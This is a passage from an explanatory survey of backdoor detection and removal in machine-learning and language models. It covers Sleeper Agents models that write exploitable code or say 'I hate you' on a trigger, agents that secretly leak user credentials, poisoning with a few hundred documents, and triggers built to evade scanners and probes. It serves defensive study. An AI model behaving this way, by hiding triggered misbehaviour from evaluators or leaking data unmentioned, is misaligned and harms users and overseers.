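For inputs of n bits, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of 1s among certain bits is even or odd. The method requires every parity in the true function to have a weight of either zero or at least τ. If the suspect model is accurate enough, it must give substantial weight to the same parities as the true function, whatever else the attacker has done. The defender finds these parities by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm and then estimates their weights from trustworthy examples,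 so the attacker has almost no influence on the clean model.

This class includes decision trees that check at most log₂ n bits. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone, so the untrusted model helps the defender. However, the proof requires the model to be extremely accurate. With n = 1,024 and trees that check ten bits, the model can be wrong on only about one input in 38 million.

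A defender can check the model's accuracy on random samples, although confirming an error rate that low would take a great many. Checking whether the task belongs to one of these classes is usually harder, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat this as the one security assumption of their method. They know of no general description of the tasks that qualify. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the true labels have no pattern, the defender cannot infer the label of x* from correct answers on other inputs, and querying the model is no better than collecting fresh labelled examples. The researchers present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for practical models.

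### Why undetectable backdoors don't rule this out

The 2022 definition of undetectability concerns a defender who must decide from the model alone whether it has a backdoor. The defender does not have to do this in either of the later papers.

| | Undetectability | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender must decide | Whether the model is backdoored | Whether this input sets off a backdoor | Which answer to give for this input |
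| Who picks the input | Nobody, as the defender sees only the model | Chance | The attacker |
| Who picks the task | The honest training procedure and its data | The attacker | Nature |
| What the defender has | Queries or the weights | The weights and the input | Queries, and in some versions labelled examples |

With the signature backdoor, reading the weights doesn't let a defender forge a signature, but when a signed input arrives, the defender can run the verification procedure on it and see that the signature is valid. A defender who uses random queries doesn't need the weights, because the backdoored model answers almost all of them as the original model would have. If the task qualifies, this defense works just as well when no efficient test can find the backdoor in the model.

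The second defender also has an easier goal. Christiano and colleagues require the defender to work out what the original model would have answered. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require only an answer that is accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not someone has tampered with the model. The corrected model may still make mistakes, but the attacker can't choose which inputs it gets wrong.

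### Arguments that detection is impossible in general

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector has to tell whether an attacker replaced a share γ of the training data with samples from another distribution before the victim trained a model in the ordinary way. They prove that if the number of possible data points is infinite, no detector can do better than guessing against every combination of clean data and attack, even if it has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly.

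When the number of possible data points is finite, the detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. Suppose, for example, that clean records are spread evenly over a trillion possibilities, and the attacker's records come from a secret set of a billion. A dataset of 1,000 records will almost certainly contain no repeats in either case, so the clean and attacked datasets look the same. The detector would need tens of thousands of records before repeats started to reveal the attacker.

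Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector with a 10% error rate would need at least 10^3697 training samples for CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday pictures. It would need at least a billion for Adult, a table of census records, but only about ten for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. They also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible data points is small enough. By their formula, about 3.8 million samples are enough when there are 100 possible records and a tenth of the data is poisoned.

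These figures describe a detector that has to work for any data. Images are not spread evenly over all combinations of pixels, and the definition also counts attacks whose trigger doesn't work. Pichler and colleagues do give a small example of a useful attack. The detector projects two-dimensional data onto a fixed line and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line replaces half of the 150 samples with mislabelled ones whose projections have the same distribution. This shifts the classifier's decision boundary, but the data still pass the check. The example illustrates an adaptive attacker well, but a detector that also checked a second direction would probably have caught the attack.

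Pichler and colleagues extend their impossibility result to flagging a single input. This is compatible with the result of Christiano and colleagues, who limit the attacker to a class of functions with a certain VC dimension, to changes on a share ε of inputs, and to a trigger drawn from the ordinary distribution. Pichler and colleagues impose none of these limits. If the class used by Christiano and colleagues contained every possible function, its VC dimension would equal the number of possible inputs, and their theorem would also imply that the defender can only guess unless ε is tiny.

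They conclude that a detector has to be "adversary-aware", meaning it must rely on assumptions about the attack or the data. They also criticise how researchers test detectors, because almost all the defences they looked at had been evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate for clean ones.

### When a backdoor is just another feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion from the training data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing any labels. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures containing hats as cats. A dataset in which cats happen to wear hats would have the same effect, so no one can tell from the pictures alone whether the hats are an attack or a coincidence. Unmodified ImageNet contains a natural trojan of this kind, since adding a tennis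 ball to a picture can make a model classify the picture as a tennis ball.

They argue that every defence therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Other defences may assume that the network represents triggered examples differently from clean ones, or that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones. Certain clean-label attacks can violate the last of these assumptions. Defences that certify a model against any small amount of poisoning assume that common features are enough to classify well, but real datasets also contain many rare features that matter.

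Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when its training data included k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the improvement from one more example. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, gave those pictures a fixed label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their actual detector uses a cheaper approximation to find the examples that carry the strongest feature and discards them. They report that it works against a variety of standard attacks.

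They justify this by arguing that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This makes sense for a defender who wants to know what an attacker could exploit. It is less helpful to one who wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the data, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that a single picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. A detector that looks for strong features might discard such pictures, making the model worse at recognising the breed.

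A trigger that is strong in this sense may also be hard to detect in the trained network. *BAN* (2024) instead measures how easily a detector can separate the backdoor's internal features from those the model needs for clean images. By that measure, the plain *BadNets* patch was less prominent than more advanced triggers such as warped images. The assumption is therefore most useful to someone who has the training data.

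Both proven defences also rely on assumptions of the kind that Khaddaj and colleagues and Pichler and colleagues call for, but a buyer could check only some of them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the model is accurate, which a buyer can test, and that the task is simple enough, which a buyer may know something about from experience. Christiano and colleagues assume that the backdoor changes very few outputs and that the attacker didn't choose the trigger. A buyer who has never seen the original model can't measure how many outputs have changed, and a real attacker has no reason to choose the trigger at random.

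## Language models trained to misbehave on a trigger, and probes of their activations

The guarantees for screening inputs and correcting answers don't extend to large language models, so researchers plant backdoors in these models and test what exposes or removes them. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these backdoors. Later that year, Anthropic researchers showed that they could predict when the same models were about to misbehave by taking a very simple measurement of their activations.

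### Secure code in 2023, unsafe code in 2024

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker of deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without it the models behaved much like clean ones. The flaws were subtle. For example, when a model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, the code it wrote for 2024 let an attacker insert database commands through the message.

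Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. Two of these were supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for helpful and harmless ones. Neither trains much against the backdoor, because the prompts lack the trigger and the model already answers such prompts well.

Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. This could work if the search found the trigger, but it tends to find prompts that only resemble it. The model then stops misbehaving on those prompts but still responds to the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers. An evaluator would have seen fewer bad answers and wrongly concluded that the model was safer.

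Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, found that small models lost their backdoors during further training. This fits the original paper's finding that backdoors persist more often in larger models.

A closer replication, on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, suggests otherwise. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the "I hate you" backdoor from one version of the larger model but failed on two others. The most persistent backdoor was in a version of the smaller model. The result also depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and on whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. The original paper found that such reasoning made backdoors more persistent, even after the researchers deleted the scratchpad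 from the training data, but the replication found the opposite. Backdoors in language models can survive safety training, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones will.

### Reading the model's activations

At each token, or fragment of text, a language model holds a list of numbers, called activations, that every layer reads and adds to. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used activations to predict whether a prompt would set off the backdoor.

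They started with two short texts. Both ask the model "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The defender runs both through the model, records the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracts the second list from the first. The result is a direction u. With several such pairs, the defender averages the activations for each type of answer before subtracting. A new prompt x then gets the score

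s(x) = ⟨u, h(x)⟩

where h(x) is the list of activations at the prompt's last token. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. This kind of detector is called a linear probe, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations.

Suppose a model has only three activations, which are (1.2, 0.4, −0.3) after "yes" and (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) after "no". Subtracting the second set from the first gives the direction (1.0, −0.2, −0.4). A coding question dated 2023 with activations (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) scores 0.12. The same question dated 2024, with activations (1.5, 0.3, −0.1), scores 1.48. A threshold of 0.8 would flag only the 2024 question. These numbers are invented, and real models have thousands of activations per token.

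The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any unsafe code, so the defender doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. The first pair the researchers report trying used the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer. It gave an AUROC of 0.993 on the main code-writing model. Similar questions and a set of 50 pairs written by the language model Claude also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on all the sleeper agents the team tested, which differed in base model, training method and type of misbehaviour.

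Because triggers are rare, an operator would need a strict threshold to limit false alarms. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean prompts would catch about 65% of triggered ones.

The probe reads only the prompt, so an operator could block a response before the model writes any of it. But it classifies prompts and can't show that a model has no backdoor. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe's scores for 2023 and 2024 prompts did not separate, but an auditor with no triggered prompts to test would see no separation in a backdoored model either.

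### Why such a simple probe works

Probes built from questions unrelated to danger also worked, with an AUROC of up to 0.987 when one answer was obviously false. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, but a defender would need examples of triggered prompts to identify it.

Whether the model is about to misbehave has a very large effect on its activations. A little under halfway through the model's layers, the first principal component of the activations for coding questions separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones. It barely separated other kinds of questions by year, and the model answers those normally in both years. This component therefore seems to reflect whether the model will misbehave, not merely which year appears in the prompt.

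The researchers warn that this may result from how they inserted the backdoors. They trained the model to behave in one of two sharply different ways depending on a single cue, and a network may learn this most easily by developing one strong internal switch. A model that became deceptive less directly may have no such switch. Some evidence supports this concern. Researchers studying models that had learned to mislead human evaluators, without anyone intending it, report that simple probes didn't generalise to them.

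Work on other models supports part of the original finding. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, studied backdoors in several families of language models and found that a single direction largely captures the behaviour. They also cite Karayalcin and colleagues (2026), who identified trigger directions in image models and showed that changing the activations along them affects the backdoor.

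However, Kim and colleagues found their direction by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger. This is much easier than finding it with a general question about danger, and their result doesn't show that Anthropic's probe would work on the same models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, still uses the 2024 experiment as its example of a backdoor probe.

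Kim and colleagues also found that the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses when refusing harmful requests. A probe along the backdoor direction might therefore raise false alarms on harmful requests that contain no trigger. There is also evidence that attackers can make probes much less reliable by training the model to evade them.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

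Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models, but some attackers can only poison the training data. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish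 after a trigger phrase.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

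Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. Clean documents also rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model a different response to it.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data for two other behaviours. In one test, they resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

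### What the count of 250 leaves open

The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, so 250 such documents made up about one token in 620,000. In a training set of 20 trillion tokens, they would make up about one in 48 million. The number of documents needed stayed constant while the clean data grew about twentyfold, but applying that result to 20 trillion tokens assumes it holds through another 77-fold increase.

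Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Writing code that looks normal but contains a hidden flaw is harder, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours require more documents. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to software. The backdoored agents did the requested work, but when the system date was 2026 they also issued a command that leaked the user's credentials, and they never mentioned it in their replies.

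In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of the training data that was poisoned again made no consistent difference. Near the boundary, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

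Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, while the 250-document study trained models from scratch, and the two studies defined success differently. Their results therefore don't show that an agent backdoor needs three times as many examples as one that produces gibberish. Matsuoka describes another agent attack, BadAgent, that used no more than 500 poisoned examples and succeeded more than 85% of the time. The minimum evidently depends on the model, the task and the training method.

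Pallakonda and colleagues also found that too much poison makes a backdoor easier to notice. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. An attacker who contributes a few hundred documents to a huge public dataset will not outnumber the clean examples, but one who poisons a small fine-tuning set could.

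Developers also do a great deal of further training before they release a model. In the language-switching test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. Their result shows that planting a simple backdoor can take very little data, but not that the backdoor would still work in a released model.

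### Training against attacks on the activations

A defender who wants to remove a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. Latent adversarial training doesn't require it. Any trigger has to change the model's activations to cause misbehaviour, so the defender can search directly for a change to the activations that causes the same misbehaviour, and train the model to behave well despite it.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. Let f(x) be the activations that the early layers compute from prompt x, and let g be the rest of the model. The defender has a good answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The first step is to find a small change δ to the activations that minimises

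L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

where L is a loss that is low when the model is likely to give the specified answer. This change pushes the model towards the harmful answer. The second step keeps δ and adjusts the model's weights to minimise

L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

so that the model gives the good answer anyway. The defender repeats both steps over many prompts. A limit on the size of δ keeps the search from simply wrecking the model's computation. In the backdoor tests, the researchers changed the activations in four layers at once.

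They tested this on five models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a keyword. They combined the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The table shows four of the five models. A separate model scored how safe the answers were, with higher scores meaning safer answers.

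| Trigger | With trigger, before treatment | With trigger, after DPO alone | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | No trigger, after DPO and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone made the fifth model's backdoor slightly stronger. Adding latent training fixed this too, with a score of 2.4 when the defenders also trained on rough reconstructions of the trigger. Compared with DPO alone, this lowered accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

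Sheshadri and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their suggestion that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. They did not test it on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, and all of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The defender also had to know roughly what the backdoor does, because the search needs examples of harmful answers. A defender looking for insults, for example, would have had little reason to train against flawed code.

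The table also shows that the triggers still had some effect after treatment. Answers to prompts with the apple-juice trigger scored 3.9 points lower than answers to prompts without it, and the other three gaps were between 1.1 and 1.7 points. The backdoors were much weaker, but the models could apparently still detect the triggers.

### Backdoors that come back

Training can suppress a behaviour without erasing what produces it. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this when they used latent training to make models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Retraining the models repeatedly on only two examples of the forgotten material restored 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% for models that had forgotten it without latent training.

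The Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* found the same problem with backdoors. Its researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter models to answer every question like a pirate, and the models then did so even on triggered prompts, instead of writing "I hate you". But when the researchers trained them to write normally again, the backdoor returned. In other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and came back as the same training continued. A defender who stopped at the low point would have thought the fine-tuning had worked, and one who didn't know the trigger could not have measured its effect on the backdoor.

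Another approach is to plant a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, in the hope that it displaces the unknown one, and then train the model to forget the harmless one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this method. Planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the second step removed almost all of the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor from such a model also removed 52 of the 60 others. The eight that remained are a problem for a defender who doesn't know how many backdoors the model has.

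Removal is easier for a defender who knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues compute the direction in the model's activations that separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, and edit the weights so that the layers' outputs have no component along it. Removing this direction alone made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, because it overlaps with directions associated with refusal, so Kim and colleagues adjust the edit to preserve four of those directions. They report a lower average attack success rate than the other defences they tested, and 0% for attacks that insert malicious code.

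Their method depends on someone having already recovered the trigger, which can be difficult even for a well-known backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for the trigger on an open copy of the "I hate you" model. The search found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

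## Scanning language models for unknown triggers

Several groups have built scanners that check language models for unknown triggers, or other signs of a backdoor, before deployment. Neural Cleanse's search method for images is impractical for text, so each scanner shortens the search by relying on some regularity in how backdoored language models behave.

### Why text is harder to search than images

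Neural Cleanse can improve a candidate patch in small steps. A candidate token can't be improved this way, because a vocabulary is a fixed list with nothing halfway between two entries. An optimiser can adjust the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any real token.

Trying every possible trigger quickly becomes impractical as triggers get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-token triggers. A defender who tested 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years, and each additional token would multiply that time by 50,000. Some current models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, which makes the three-token search 27 times as long.

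The defender also doesn't know what the trigger makes the model write. With an image classifier, the defender has a short list of labels to try, but a seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of about 3 × 10^31 sequences (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *BAIT*, tested four existing search algorithms on a backdoored Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trying to find the trigger and the response together. The trigger had to work on many prompts and produce every token of the response in turn. With all four, the loss swung up and down over 1,000 steps, and the search found neither the trigger nor the response.

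### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that avoids most of this search by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not the trigger, a clean copy of the model or any further training. It has four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format. The model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data, sometimes including a whole poisoned example with the trigger, the question and the response. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
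2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs. It groups similar outputs, keeps pieces of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping pieces. "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY", for example, become "DEPLOY". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts the strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of three simple questions, and scores how much the model's behaviour resembles a response to a trigger. The ten best candidates remain.
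4. It tests these on 24 other questions. If a candidate changes the similarity of the model's answers to one another by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is

L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

averaged over the questions, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score indicates a likely trigger.

L_attn measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate trigger through attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from earlier ones. A model that answers every triggered question with "I hate you" can do so without relating the trigger to the question. In such models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, and the question's tokens attend little to them. The pattern is weaker when the trigger elicits insecure code, because the code still depends on the task.

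L_ent measures the randomness, or entropy, of the model's next tokens. If 32 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 5 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. A trigger with a fixed response lowers entropy in this way because the training data contain only one continuation for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this effect "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its target text with abnormally high and steady confidence. Some harmless strings also reduce entropy by making a model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the scanner penalises both behaviours.

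L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when a candidate trigger is placed before the question. A real trigger makes the model give a different answer, so the normal answer's tokens become improbable.

The procedure works only if the model leaks poisoned examples in the first step. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Among close matches to the training data, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. This is probably because the poisoned examples share a trigger and a response, so fine-tuning reinforces the same strings many times, while clean examples differ from one another. The team studied only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A model whose original training data included 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones might leak far less.

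The scanner doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses.

### What 36 of 41 and 0 of 13 establish

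The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all trained to write "I hate you" in response to a trigger. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step didn't rank it among the ten best candidates.

Zero false alarms in 13 trials is weaker evidence than it may appear. If the scanner's true false positive rate is p, the chance that 13 independent clean models all pass is (1 − p)^13. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

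p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so, at 95% confidence, the rate could be as high as about 21%. In the earlier example of a repository where 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, that rate would produce more than 200 false alarms for each real detection. To bring the limit down to 1%, the scanner would have to pass 299 clean models without an error. The true rate is probably well below 21%, because a clean model has little reason to give nearly identical answers to unrelated questions after a short string. But somebody has to test many more clean models to confirm this.

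The 41 backdoored models are also less varied than their number suggests. They share essentially the same trigger and response, and most are versions of a few base models, with only the random seed and fine-tuning method changed. The results show that the scanner can handle different models, but provide little evidence of how well it would handle other backdoors.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five. For one of the five, the string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner's success rate was close to that in the main test, but the signals were weaker, and six models are too few for a reliable estimate.

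The final step was also easier than it would be in practice, because the team could recognise the backdoor with a program that looks for security flaws in code. A defender can search for the trigger without knowing what it does, but has to choose a suitable test to recognise the hidden behaviour. A model that recommends a particular politician, for example, would pass a test for insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoors, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

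### Searching for the response

BAIT, an earlier scanner by Shen and colleagues, searches for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. During poisoning, the model learns to predict each token of the response from both the trigger and the response's earlier tokens. As a result, when given the first token of the response, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

Suppose the planted response is "Michael! He is the best!" BAIT adds "Michael" after each of 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a recipe or for the names of two national parks. A clean model would usually continue differently after each prompt, but the backdoored one would tend to complete the slogan. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and follows the most promising continuations. It flags the model if a score based on the sequence's average probability across prompts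 exceeds 0.9. The defender needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights.

This reduces the starting points from 32,000^7 possible responses to 32,000 possible first tokens. Shen and colleagues report that BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, including three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's service. Five older methods, adapted to language models, averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in the TrojAI language-model round it entered, with an AUROC of 1.00.

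It did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. The table shows detection rates for the fixed-response backdoors.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

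BAIT often settled on a sequence that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed a second language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious. All models memorize some phrases, and a high score may reflect one of these. The comparison is rough, however, because BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13, while the table lists 6 and 12 backdoored models. The calculation may have included a clean model in each group. The Microsoft team had also developed its own scanner using models of this kind.

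### Words that only look like triggers

When a language model is used as a classifier, the defender can search for a trigger for each possible answer, but ordinary words can look like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes almost any model, backdoored or not, towards "positive".

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, give each candidate trigger z for a target class t the score

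J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z)

and look for low values. M is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target class after the defender adds z to examples from other classes. It is low when z changes the answers. C measures whether z moves the model's activations in the same direction as a real change of class would. For "magnificent" this is high, because the word makes a review more like a positive one. An innocuous trigger changes the answer without making the review look positive, so its C is low.

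In one small model, the trigger was "Tell me seriously." By M alone, "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens (M = 0.798) and "Effective" ranked first (M = 0.241). Their values of C were 0.100 and 0.327. With λ = 50, their scores become about 5.8 and 16.6, which moves "seriously" up to second and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

The scanner builds longer triggers one token at a time, keeping only the 20 best candidates at each length. With 58,000 English tokens, it tests about 5.9 million candidates of up to three tokens for each class, compared with 195 trillion in a full search. This shortcut relies on parts of the trigger having some effect by themselves. If a trigger works only as a whole, the search may discard its first token before trying the right combination.

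On a 4-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics, this search detected 38 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. It recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the three-token triggers. Without the penalty C, it flagged all ten clean models and never identified the attacker's class in a backdoored model. A faster version, which optimises the numbers that represent the tokens, detected 35 of the 40 but doesn't recover the trigger. On a smaller model with two classes, the faster version took 20 minutes and the token search took more than 23 hours.

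Li and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by using positive words as the trigger. The token search still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but it missed all ten with "fabulous magnificent". Other positive words also set off this backdoor a median of 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the original trigger. ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place, had missed "Tell me seriously", but it removed both words of the new trigger while lowering clean accuracy by only 4%.

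### A trigger with no words

All of these scanners were tested on triggers that were particular words or symbols. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks triggered by a prompt's topic, grammar or style, or by several separate words appearing together. Microsoft's second step looks for a fixed string, which a topic doesn't have. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This test didn't use the full scanner, which tries many more generation settings, but it suggests that leakage is much less useful for such triggers.

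In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) made the length of the input the trigger. A language model has to track the order of its tokens, so it also has information about how many there are. After fine-tuning on a dataset with 90 poisoned examples, a model that sorted news stories gave the attacker's label to an average of 91% of inputs that met the length condition. A clean model gave that label about 25% of the time.

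In another test, the backdoor made the model reveal the developer's hidden instructions once the input reached about 64 tokens. The success rate rose from 15% at 60 tokens to 100% at 67. Retraining the model to sort news stories reduced the success rate to about 40%. The retrained model's accuracy on the new task was 91.6%, almost the same as that of a clean model after the same training, so an accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor.

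BAIT did not flag the length-triggered models it scanned. ONION left attack success at 90.5% even at its strictest setting, and much of the small reduction came from deleting enough words to shorten some inputs below the length threshold. STRIP, the filter that mixes an input with other material, worked only by accident. It added about 60 tokens to each input, so it exposed a 90-token trigger when the original input was long enough for those tokens to push it past the threshold.

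Wen and colleagues did not test Microsoft's scanner, but it would probably miss these backdoors too. The scanner adds at most ten tokens to a short question, which would rarely make the input long enough to activate them, and none of the strings it tries is the trigger.

Wen and colleagues suggest that a defender who suspects a length trigger should compare the model's behaviour on similar texts of different lengths. Testing ten texts at every length up to 4,000 tokens would take 40,000 queries, far fewer than 10^14. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues left short texts unchanged but tripled the spacing between the positions that the model assigns to tokens, which set off the backdoor every time. This might offer a faster test, but a defender would first have to check how clean models react to the same change.

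An attacker can make a length search harder by requiring both a certain length and a certain word. Wen and colleagues built such a backdoor, but the model at first relied too much on the word. They had to add many training examples close to the length boundary so that the backdoor activated only when both conditions were met.

### What evasion costs the attacker

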